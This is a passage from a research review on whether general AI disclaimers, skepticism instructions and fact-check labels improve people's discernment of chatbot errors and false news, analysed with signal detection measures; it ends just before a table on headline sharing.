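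The share of wrong items also matters, because people may adjust their caution to it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to search for information, aimed to make half of the chatbot's initial answers wrong. If both mistakes are equally bad, a user with a d′ of 1 should set c at 0 in such a test, but at −2.2 with a chatbot that is wrong a tenth of the time, so her caution in the experiment would be a poor guide to her caution in everyday use. In theory, d′ does not depend on the share of wrong items, and researchers could check this by giving different groups different shares.

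A test with mostly false items can make an intervention appear to increase general distrust. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, raises this possibility about programs that prepare people for misinformation. In one evaluation of a fake-news game, people rated seven fake posts and two true ones before playing and again afterward. Anyone who noticed in the first round that most posts were fake had a reason to be more skeptical in the second, regardless of what the game taught. A control group that rated the same posts twice without playing would show how much of the change came from the test itself.

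At a realistic error rate of 4%, a chatbot would give about one wrong answer in a 30-question quiz, far too few to estimate a participant's false-alarm rate (the share of wrong answers they accept). Even with nine wrong answers, accepting one more changes that rate by 11 percentage points.

Small numbers of items also distort d′ when a participant makes no mistakes. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used the standard correction for rates of 0% and 100%. With this correction, a participant who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of 3.6 when judging 21 correct answers and nine wrong ones, but 3.1 when judging 12 correct answers and four wrong ones. Studies with different numbers of items are therefore hard to compare when many participants have rates near 0% or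 100%.

Very easy or very hard items can hide a real effect. If everyone already spots the errors, a warning cannot improve detection. Pak and colleagues reduced this risk by trying 45 questions on eight students and keeping the 30 hardest, and Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers and appraisers. If participants need another source to detect the errors but the study doesn't let them look anything up, a warning cannot help by prompting checks.

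Confidence ratings help when the two bell curves differ in width, because measuring the area under a curve drawn from several cut-offs does not require equal widths.

### Judging truth or finishing a task

One drawback of asking for ratings is that it alerts participants that some answers may be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people using an organization's chatbot are usually trying to finish a task, and that people rarely assess whether something is true unless a cue prompts them. The students in Pak and colleagues' quiz rated the chatbot's expertise, the quality of its response and their trust in it before answering each question, and then learned whether they were right, so they may have been more watchful than a customer asking a chatbot about a refund.

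A study can reduce this problem by recording which of the chatbot's claims people use during a task and asking for confidence ratings only afterward. Blanchard and colleagues also recommend measuring skepticism, verification and reliance separately, and recording behavior such as opening a source or revising an answer. These records would show at which step a warning failed.

### What a study should report

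At a minimum, researchers should report four counts for each group: correct outputs accepted, correct outputs rejected, wrong outputs accepted and wrong outputs rejected. Readers can then calculate the acceptance rates, approximate values of d′ and c, and users' accuracy with a chatbot that has a different error rate. With these counts, readers could also have told which totals Pak and colleagues used to calculate their percentages.

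Researchers should calculate d′ and c for each participant or with a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between items. They should report the change in d′ and the change in c, with the uncertainty in each. They should also state which outcome they treat as the signal and how they handle rates of 0% and 100%. If they collect ratings, they should add the area under the ROC curve. They should say whether participants knew that some answers were wrong, whether participants could look things up, and how often they did.

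## Do general warnings help users catch a chatbot's errors?

General warnings do not reliably help people catch a chatbot's errors. In one experiment, a warning on every answer lowered belief in false answers and left belief in true ones about the same, a pattern consistent with better discernment. Across four other experiments, telling people to stay skeptical made them slightly worse at using good advice and did not clearly protect them from bad advice. Several other trials tested only misleading or disputed material, so they cannot show whether a warning improved discernment.

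### An instruction to stay skeptical

The Paderborn University paper *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments with 131 people, 61 in a laboratory and 70 online. In two of the experiments, participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real photographs or AI-generated fakes. Everyone judged 216 images alone in a first session, then made 216 judgments in a second session with advice from what they believed was an AI.

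The researchers had made up the advice themselves, so they knew which advice was wrong. The advice had a 90% chance of being right in the first and last thirds of the session. In the middle third, the error phase, the chance fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45%.

Before the second session, the researchers told both groups that the AI had done very well in a test, that it might still make some errors, and that participants should use its classifications. To encourage skepticism, they also told one group that the AI's errors can be obvious to humans, that intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Since both groups knew that the AI could be wrong, the experiments tested the effect of emphasizing this.

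The d′ in these experiments measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart, such as real from fake, not how well they told right advice from wrong advice. Someone who copied all the advice of an AI that was right 90% of the time would get a d′ of about 2.6 on the images while showing no discernment about the advice. Participants averaged 2.0 in the first phase, so they would have done better by copying. In the error phase, copying would have given them about 0.5, and they averaged 1.3 with the neutral instruction and 1.4 with the skeptical one. Both groups returned to 2.0 in the last phase.

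The main result is that d′ rose by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the skeptical group between the session without advice and the session with it. The researchers had expected the skeptical group to do better. When the advice was right, the skeptical group gained 0.13 less than the neutral group, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. When the advice was wrong, both groups did worse than they had alone. The skeptical instruction may have reduced that harm by 0.07, but the interval included zero.

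A small rise in caution would produce this pattern of less help from right advice and perhaps a little less harm from wrong advice. The two groups differed even less on the direct measures of reliance. They accepted about the same share of the advice and switched to the AI's answer about equally often when it contradicted their earlier judgment. Both groups showed some discernment, accepting wrong advice less often than right advice, but the instruction did not improve it.

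The results also varied across the four experiments. The skeptical instruction seemed to help with the shapes in the laboratory but hurt with the same shapes online, and it made little difference with the pictures. The researchers could not explain the variation, which may be due to chance because each experiment had so few people.

Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the advised session. The ratings hardly changed when the advice fell to 75% accuracy, but trust fell and distrust rose after the blocks at 60% and 45%. (The paper's abstract reverses these directions.) When the advice improved, participants' performance and reported use of the advice recovered, but their trust and distrust ratings did not.

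Participants who reported more trust gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice. *The Decision to Verify* describes a similar pattern among people who used a chatbot to search for information. Those with more trust in chatbots were more accurate when its first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In both studies, trust seems to reflect how readily people accept answers more than how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. A warning that only lowers trust will probably replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

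### A warning on every answer

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, report the best result for a general warning. They had ChatGPT write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: one genuine, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. In one case the correct color was white. The minor hallucination changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the major one changed it to neon green and added that space agencies were keeping this secret.

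The 419 participants each saw six answers of each kind and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. For about half of them, every answer carried a tag based on ChatGPT's earlier notice about people, places, or facts.

| Average accuracy rating | No warning | Warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 |
| Major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 |

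Both falls were statistically significant, but the change for genuine answers was not. Nahar and colleagues also found a significant interaction (p = 0.008), which a claim of better discernment requires.

The effects were small. The warning accounted for about 1% of the variation between people in how they rated minor hallucinations and about 2% for major ones. People who saw the warning on every answer marked 32% of minor hallucinations as inaccurate, compared with 25% without it, and 57% of major ones, compared with 48%.

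The study could still have missed a small fall in ratings of genuine answers. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.08 points to a rise of about 0.12. Even a fall of 0.08 would be half the estimated fall for minor hallucinations, so the warning almost certainly did not lower all ratings by the same amount.

The warning could still have produced these averages without improving discernment. It might have made people more willing to choose "somewhat inaccurate" instead of "unsure", without changing how they used the top of the scale. Hallucinated answers receive more doubtful ratings than genuine ones, so their averages would fall further even if nobody had become better at telling the two apart. Higham and colleagues' objection to comparing average ratings applies here.

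The published detection rates aren't enough to show whether discernment improved. Nahar and colleagues counted a genuine answer as correctly judged if a participant rated it 4 or 5, and a hallucination if a participant rated it 1 or 2. The two rates use different cut-offs, so they can't be combined into a d′. Comparing the area under the ROC curve, calculated from the individual ratings, would show any improvement.

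The test also differed from ordinary use because 12 of the 18 answers contained hallucinations. A reader who distrusted every answer would have been right two-thirds of the time.

Before rating each answer, participants could click buttons to like, dislike or share it. The warning raised the percentage of answers they disliked from 27% to 31%, but the increase was significant only for hallucinations. It had no detectable effect on likes or shares, so people who saw the warning were about as willing as others to pass on a false answer.

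### Trials without a right answer to accept

The trial that most directly tested the current wording of ChatGPT's warning cannot measure discernment. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. Some students saw a prominent notice with the feedback that read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

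Students switched 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have more than halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them.

Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made the cases ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched was neither falling for an error nor accepting a correction. The trial measured willingness to take advice, which is closer to the criterion than to d′. It could not show whether the notice made students better at spotting ChatGPT's mistakes.

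Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could not lower their trust much further. They calculated that the students gave its advice a weight of 0.15, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average in earlier research on advice was 0.30. The comparison is loose because much of that research let people move a numerical estimate partway toward the advice, while these students could only keep their answer or switch it. The trial also had no group that began with high trust, which would have tested the explanation better.

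The notice may have prompted some thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

A longer warning can lower people's trust in AI without making them more resistant to what it writes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 US adults. Most participants read a misleading ChatGPT-generated article in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with statements on the subject.

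In the first experiment, some participants were shown ChatGPT's notice after the article. The notice did not significantly affect their trust in AI or how much the article influenced them. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human bias and produce false claims. This passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had not read the passage.

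In the second experiment, the article included invented experts and statistics, and the passage discrediting AI was longer. The passage again lowered trust, but its effect on the article's influence was again not significant (p = 0.07). Other participants read a short debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarized the criticisms of trickle-down economics. The debunking reduced the article's influence, but not by significantly more than the passage discrediting AI. When participants read both the passage and the debunking, the article had no detectable influence.

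Spearing and colleagues think participants may have known too little economics to find the flaws themselves. If so, the passage made them skeptical but gave them no way to act on their skepticism, and the debunking supplied some of the knowledge they lacked.

*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, a later experiment with 400 people, had more success with the same approach, using a misleading article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Explaining how AI-generated information can mislead people reduced both their trust in AI and the article's effect on their beliefs. The explanation worked better with an educational activity, but neither version completely removed the article's influence.

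All three experiments used misleading articles, with no accurate article on the same subject for comparison. The passages that discredited AI might have lowered belief in an accurate article just as much, as general warnings about news sometimes do.

### Disclaimers as a sign of honesty

A disclaimer meant to make users cautious might also increase their trust, because a system that admits its limits can seem honest. Todkar (2026) reports in *The Transparency Trap* that some people read AI disclaimers this way. One respondent wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which made them more confident in the information.

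The study is small and exploratory, and its author is a student. Its 52 respondents, most highly educated, rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI that had either no disclaimer or a disclaimer in one of three positions. The evidence for the honesty interpretation comes from open-ended answers, and Todkar does not report how many respondents gave that interpretation.

The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. They rated its influence between 3.2 and 3.4 on a five-point scale when there was a disclaimer, and 3.1 when there was none. These ratings are weak evidence of how disclaimers affect people, since even those who never saw one reported moderate influence. Some people clearly read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but the study cannot show how common this is or whether it changes which answers people accept.

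*Always Check Important Information!* provides stronger evidence from three experiments on AI-generated scientific information. In the third, a basic disclaimer did not change how people perceived the text. A disclaimer about the AI's limitations raised credibility ratings, as the honesty explanation predicts. But a disclaimer about its strengths also raised them, so honesty about weaknesses cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps people find a text more credible when it comes with any information about the system that produced it.

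### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, any of which could explain why one warning worked and others did not.

| Experiment | When the warning appeared | What participants did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interacting with fallible AI* | Once, before the task | Classified images | Slightly less gain from right advice |
| Nahar and colleagues | On every answer | Rated accuracy | Lower ratings for false answers only |
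| Kıyak and colleagues | With ChatGPT's feedback | Chose a diagnosis | None detected |
| Spearing and colleagues (ChatGPT's notice) | Once, after the article | Gave opinions on economics | None detected |

The studies' results may differ because participants had different tasks. Only Nahar and colleagues asked people how accurate each answer was, and their question told people to look for errors. Participants in the other studies were trying to finish another task. This explanation fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that the warning changed accuracy ratings but not likes or shares. It fits less well with the rise in dislikes, because people clicked dislike before they rated the answer's accuracy, although after the first few answers they knew the accuracy question was coming.

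The basic disclaimer's lack of effect in *Always Check Important Information!* is harder to explain, because participants there also judged the text. The result is compatible with Nahar and colleagues' finding if the text was accurate, since their warning did not lower ratings of genuine answers either.

The Paderborn researchers raise the possibility that people may forget a warning they saw only at the start, and they compare two earlier studies. Metzger and colleagues found that a disclaimer before the conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer that stayed in view reduced over-reliance. *Fakes of Varying Shades*, which put tags on every answer, fits the same pattern.

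The medical trial does not fit it, because the notice came with the advice and still made no difference. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Bo and colleagues later compared a persistent disclaimer with highlighting and another design, all three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

People may stop noticing a warning they have seen hundreds of times, or may have already learned all they can from it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. In that survey, 70% already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so the warning "AI can make mistakes" would tell them nothing new. Only 2% believed it never makes mistakes.

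Respondents found general statements about mistakes less helpful than instructions such as "verify the results". Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to stop repeating vague warnings to regular users and instead explain how to check the results. But the survey asked which phrases people liked or found helpful, and people may like an instruction without following it.

Some respondents said they had checked AI's answers at first and stopped as they came to trust it. People who stop because the answers keep turning out right may be right to check less. Habituation can look similar, but it happens when users stop noticing the notice through repeated exposure, regardless of how accurate the chatbot is. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow users for weeks and vary how often the notice appears and how often the chatbot is wrong.

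Habituation during an experiment cannot explain why the results conflict. The warning that worked appeared 18 times in about 15 minutes, while ChatGPT's notice appeared only once in the trickle-down experiment and had no effect. Habituation before the experiment might matter more, because the medical students and the readers of the economics article saw ChatGPT's own wording, which many of them would have encountered before. But Nahar and colleagues also adapted a ChatGPT notice, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

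A warning may make people look again, but that helps only if they can recognize what is wrong. Neon green is easier to recognize as an error than pale violet, and ratings fell more for major hallucinations than for minor ones. Readers who knew little economics could not easily tell that an expert or a statistic was invented. The medical cases had no definite error to find.

This explanation has the most support of the four, but it is also the least encouraging for general warnings, because it implies that they help most with errors people are already fairly likely to catch. Even without a warning, people in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues marked major hallucinations as inaccurate about twice as often as minor ones.

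People can also become more cautious after seeing errors, without any warning. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people in which 10%, 30% or 50% of an AI's diagrams contained planted errors. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Using a tool less when it fails more is a sensible overall adjustment, but it does not show that people could pick out the bad diagrams.

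### What the evidence supports

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they examined. Information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising, but they found few studies of it.

The review's conclusion about general warnings draws on the medical trial, the work by Spearing and colleagues, and the comparison by Bo and colleagues. Only the last could distinguish better discernment from more caution. The review does not cover the Paderborn experiments or *Fakes of Varying Shades*, which tested both right and wrong material and reached different results. With these included, the evidence is mixed. It gives an organization little reason to rely on a general warning, but it does not show that every general warning is useless.

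A notice that persuades people to check a chatbot's answers still leaves them to decide what to check and how. About three-quarters of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question on checking said they did it at least sometimes, and a quarter described comparing the answer with other sources. But 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, and people who rely on that signal will miss plausible errors.

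In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer didn't check misleading information from the airline's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told the customer.

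## What do warnings and fact-checks do to belief in true news?

General warnings about false news can also lower belief in true news, though usually only slightly. Fact-checks and labels on particular stories reduce belief in false stories more than general warnings do, and in most studies they lower belief in true stories less. News researchers have tested these effects on far more people than chatbot researchers have, and they also know more about how people judge news without warnings.

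### Judging news without a warning

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. The participants rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. On average they rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news. (This is Cohen's d, a difference between average ratings, and not the d′ of signal detection theory.)

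People made slightly larger errors about true news than about false news (a difference of 0.32 standard deviations). Pfänder and Altay define an error as the distance between a rating and the best possible rating, so calling a true story "somewhat accurate" counts as a small error.

There is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in fake news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, estimate from earlier experiments that people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news. A reader with those rates could improve by at most 40 percentage points on true news and 30 on fake news. Her response bias (c) is about 0.14, so she is already a little skeptical, and a warning that only raises c would make her reject more true news, which is already her larger error. However, the extra room for improvement doesn't mean that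 belief in true news is easy to raise.

This average combines different responses to political news. People were skeptical of news that went against their politics (0.58), but showed no clear bias either way toward news that suited them. Results also varied with how researchers chose headlines. In three papers, they collected headlines as news outlets published them instead of picking false stories from fact-checking sites. People were less discerning about these headlines and erred toward believing them.

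### A general warning compared with labels

For *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2017 that showed 2,561 people in the US six false political headlines and three true ones, without their sources. Some participants first saw a general warning modeled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. Some saw four of the six false headlines tagged either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by two fact-checking sites. Everyone rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4. The table shows how each measure on its own changed the ratings.

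| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 (tagged headlines) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 (tagged headlines) | +0.03 (not significant) |

The general warning lowered ratings of true headlines at least as much as ratings of false ones, with no significant difference between the two drops. This looks like blanket skepticism. The tags worked better. Without a tag, 29% of people accepted a false headline as accurate, compared with 19% when it was tagged "Disputed" and 16% when it was tagged "Rated false". But the tags marked which headlines to doubt, so these results do not show that people got better at judging headlines on their own. Whether tags make people more willing to believe untagged false headlines is a separate question.

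Clayton and colleagues suggest that the warning may have produced a "tainted truth" effect, which psychologists have found in eyewitnesses. Witnesses warned that they may have received misleading information sometimes overcorrect and recognize fewer true details. In eyewitness research too, warnings that identify the misleading details reduce memory errors more than general warnings do, according to *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*.

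The tags may have reduced the general warning's harm to belief in true headlines, although the warning did not make the tags more effective. The warning changed ratings of true headlines by −0.12 among people who saw no tags. Summing the published estimates puts the change at −0.03 among people who also saw "Disputed" tags and +0.02 among those who saw "Rated false" tags. Only the +0.02 differs significantly from the −0.12. Perhaps the tags gave warned readers something specific to doubt. Clayton and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, so it needs a new test.

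### Six interventions in three countries

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran a broader test with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants in six groups saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, and a control group saw none of them. Everyone then rated three true claims and two invented ones from 1 to 4.

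Hoes and colleagues tested six interventions: two versions each of fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, with the second version designed to cause less skepticism. The first fact-check emphasized who had made a false claim, and the second emphasized the claim itself. The first set of tips explained how to spot fake news, and the second explained how to spot biased news. The first form of coverage described misinformation without saying how common it was, and the second added that it was not widespread.

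The table shows the change in average ratings compared with the control group. A dash means no significant change.

| | US, false claims | US, true claims | Poland, false claims | Poland, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check, speaker | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check, claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips, fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips, biased news | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
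| Coverage, no context | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| Coverage, with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

Hoes and colleagues also calculated difference scores (the average rating of true claims minus that of false ones), which can change when people simply become more cautious. By this measure, both fact-checks improved discernment in the United States, and no other intervention improved it in any country. News coverage without context made discernment worse in Poland. In Hong Kong, no intervention had a significant effect, although the estimates pointed in similar directions.

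The redesigned versions almost never differed significantly from the originals, and the tips about bias lowered belief in true claims without lowering belief in false ones. The comparison between versions was weak, because 30% to 38% of participants in each country failed a question checking whether they had taken in what was distinctive about their posts. These failures cast less doubt on the comparison with the control group, because the results held among participants who passed.

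According to the paper's summary, all the interventions reduced belief in both false and true information. The results by country are less uniform. One fact-check in the United States and a different one in Poland lowered belief in false claims without significantly lowering belief in true ones. The tips for spotting fake news, which most resemble the warning that Clayton and colleagues tested, did not significantly lower belief in true claims in either country. They may still have lowered it, because the margins of error were around 0.1 and the study would have missed a drop of that size about half the time.

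The study also used only three true claims. The margins of error allow for differences between people but not between claims, so a different three might have given different results. But true claims were in the majority and the control group rated the same ones, so the skepticism cannot have come from a test made up mostly of false items, a concern that van der Linden and colleagues raise about some studies.

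When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects on belief in both false and true claims had disappeared.

### Is the loss avoidable?

Later work suggests that corrections can improve discernment and raise skepticism at once. In *Gains, Limits, and Side-Effects of Disinformation Interventions* (2026), Gehle and colleagues tested corrections on 1,275 people in Germany, using claims about migration and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They used signal detection theory to separate discernment from general skepticism. The corrections improved discernment, especially among people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking. For the claims about Ukraine, they also made people more likely to call statements false in general.

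That extra caution was not necessarily harmful. People started out too ready to believe statements about Ukraine, so a small shift toward skepticism could have brought them closer to a neutral criterion. A different exercise in which participants affirmed their personal values did bring them closer to it. Fact-checks did not remove people's tendency to accept statements that fit their own views, according to *Asymmetries of Congruence in Mis- and Disinformation Engagement* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a conference talk by Gehle about German survey data on the same two topics.

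Other studies found no loss of belief in true information. *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation What Works* (2024), a policy brief from Democratic Erosion, reviews tests of nine interventions against false election claims and concludes that corrections did not make people distrust truthful information. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues gave 749 US adults one of four briefings or none. The fullest briefing described persuasion strategies common in false claims, such as appeals to fear, and reminded people that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false.

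Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 on a seven-point scale in all five groups. But the formal test could only rule out differences larger than 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a loss the size of the one Clayton and colleagues found, which was 0.12 standard deviations. The fullest briefing did not significantly widen the average gap between ratings of true and false claims, although it did widen the gap for claims on topics participants found unfamiliar.

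The effect may also depend on the news topic. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that literacy tips made US adults more skeptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news, even though similar tips had improved discernment of political news. Overall, these interventions can make people more skeptical of true news, but they don't always do so.

### Do small losses outweigh larger gains?

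Hoes and colleagues argue that the harm from a small drop in belief in true news can outweigh the benefit of a larger drop in belief in false news, because people see far more true news. Acerbi and colleagues had already built a simple model of this argument. They assume that 5% of the news people see is misinformation, and score a population by the share of all news that is reliable and accepted, minus the share that is misinformation and accepted.

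In one set of simulations, people accept 57 of 95 reliable news items and 1.5 of five pieces of misinformation. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of 55.5. If people stopped believing misinformation altogether, the score would rise to only 57. Acerbi and colleagues, who ran the simulations, report that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point would have the same effect. Their formula gives a figure closer to 1.6 points, but the argument hardly changes. A warning that ended all belief in misinformation would not improve the score if it also lowered acceptance of reliable news by 1.6 points.

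The same reasoning applies to the American results in the table. The fact-check that emphasized the speaker lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. If 5% of the claims people meet are false, belief in true claims falls almost six times as much in total as belief in false ones. The total fall is larger for false claims only if they make up more than about 23% of all claims. For news coverage without context, that threshold is about 47%.

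Estimates of how much misinformation people see vary widely. Acerbi and colleagues cite studies that put it at 0.7% to 6% of Americans' online news. Most large studies of this kind count everything from unreliable outlets as misinformation and leave out personal posts, group chats and memes. The Pulitzer Center explains that a much lower figure, 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, covers only clearly fabricated news. In Undark's podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the psychologist Sander van der Linden says misleading health information may make up 20% or 30% of what people see in their feeds. Near the top of that range, the fact-check would be worthwhile, but the news coverage still would not.

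These sums weight every change in belief equally. Believing one false claim about a medicine could do more harm than doubting many true reports about politics. Acerbi and colleagues reply that an accurate report could counter each false one, so believing the accurate report would do as much good as believing the false one does harm. That holds only if people see the accurate report. Many of the losses of belief in true news may also be harmless, because a reader who moves from "very accurate" to "somewhat accurate" on a true story still believes it.

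The short duration of the effects weakens the argument further. If gains and losses both disappear within a week, their ratio stays the same, but a single fact-check or article does little lasting good or harm. The argument matters most for people who see warnings day after day, but Hoes and colleagues showed their posts only once.

Fact-checks that confirm true news might affect belief for longer than those that debunk false news. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, showed about 600 people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the 2024 Olympics, each followed by a fact-check. About three weeks later, participants rated the confirmed true statements 2.20 on a scale from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate), compared with 3.13 before the fact-check. They rated new true statements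 3.40. They rated debunked false claims about the same as new false claims.

Wack and colleagues credit the fact-checks for the lasting rise in belief, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. Participants had seen the old true statements before but not the new ones, so repetition alone could have made the old ones more believable. The Games also took place between the two surveys, and people may have learned from the news that some of the statements were true.

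### What carries over to chatbots

The exposure argument applies to chatbots too, but the break-even figures of 23% and 47% do not, because they depend on how much each intervention changed belief in those particular claims.

The finding that people are slightly too skeptical of true news may not apply to chatbots. Fact-checked false news is often sensational or politically slanted, which helps readers recognize it, whereas a chatbot's errors usually read like the rest of its answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, people who saw no warning gave ratings about 1.0 point from the ideal for genuine ChatGPT answers and 1.6 to 2.3 points from it for hallucinations. By Pfänder and Altay's measure, those readers were too trusting, with more room to lower their belief in wrong answers than to raise their belief in right ones.

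News readers can also protect themselves by choosing their sources. People's trust in news outlets closely matches fact-checkers' ratings, and Pfänder and Altay suggest that readers may avoid false news mainly by avoiding unreliable outlets. A reader who sees a warning can stop trusting a dubious website and still trust a good newspaper. A chatbot user gets right and wrong answers from the same system, so if she loses trust in it, she may reject both. The experiment by Clayton and colleagues hid the sources, so in this respect it is closer to chatbot use than ordinary news reading is.

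All these news experiments differ from AI use at work because participants were rating accuracy, not trying to finish a task. A fall of a tenth of a point on a four-point scale might not change whether an employee copies an AI's answer into a form, so a warning's benefits and harms could both be smaller in practice.

Fact-checks are also harder to supply for chatbot answers. One fact-check can serve everyone who sees a widely shared story, but a chatbot often writes an answer for a single person, who reads it within seconds. No human fact-checker could label it in time, so software would have to supply any equivalent of the "Rated false" tag.

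## What happens when only some items carry a label?

Fact-checkers can label only some of the false stories in circulation. A reader who notices the labels may conclude that unlabeled stories have passed a check, and believe them more. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. It is smaller than the labels' effect on labeled stories, but it could apply to far more stories. A general warning, by contrast, tends to make people more cautious.

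### Why a missing tag is evidence

Suppose half of all headlines are true. Fact-checkers examine a random fifth of the headlines and correctly tag every false one among them. Out of 1,000 headlines, they tag 100 of the 500 false ones, which leaves 400 false and 500 true headlines untagged. So 56% of the untagged headlines are true, and a reader who knew nothing else about an untagged headline should raise her estimate that it is true from 50% to 56%.

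Bayes' rule gives the general result. If p is the share of headlines that are true and q is the share that checkers examine, then:

P(true | no tag) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If the checkers examine three quarters of the headlines, only 125 false ones stay untagged, and the probability rises to 80%.

Now suppose the checkers also put a "verified" tag on each headline they find to be true. If they check a fifth of the headlines, 400 true and 400 false ones stay untagged, so an untagged headline has a 50% chance of being true, the same as before any checking. This holds for any q below 1, because checking removes true and false headlines from the untagged pile at the same rate.

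*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of this kind that also allows for checkers' mistakes. Mistakes weaken the inference but don't remove it, provided the checkers do better than chance. If checkers misjudge a tenth of the headlines they examine, the 56% falls to 54% and the 80% to 74%.

It is reasonable to trust untagged headlines a little more. Their odds of error are lower, so in signal detection terms the best cut-off is lower too. But a reader may overestimate how many headlines the checkers have examined. If she assumes they have examined three quarters when they have examined a fifth, she will think an untagged headline has an 80% chance of being true when the chance is 56%.

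### Two experiments with tagged headlines

In their first study, run in July and August 2017, Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. One group saw no tags, while the other saw six of the false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Facebook had introduced this tag after the 2016 election.

The tag lowered ratings of the headlines that carried it by 3.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of untagged headlines rose by 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.8. The rise was about the same for true and false headlines, so people trusted untagged headlines more without getting better at telling which were true.

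Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag or didn't understand it. When the researchers asked some of the tagged group about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

The second study, in February 2019, used a more conspicuous label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants all said they would share political content on social media. They saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. The researchers told them that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, and a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones.

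The table shows how often people said they would share each kind of headline. The last two rows combine stamped and unstamped headlines in the proportions that participants saw.

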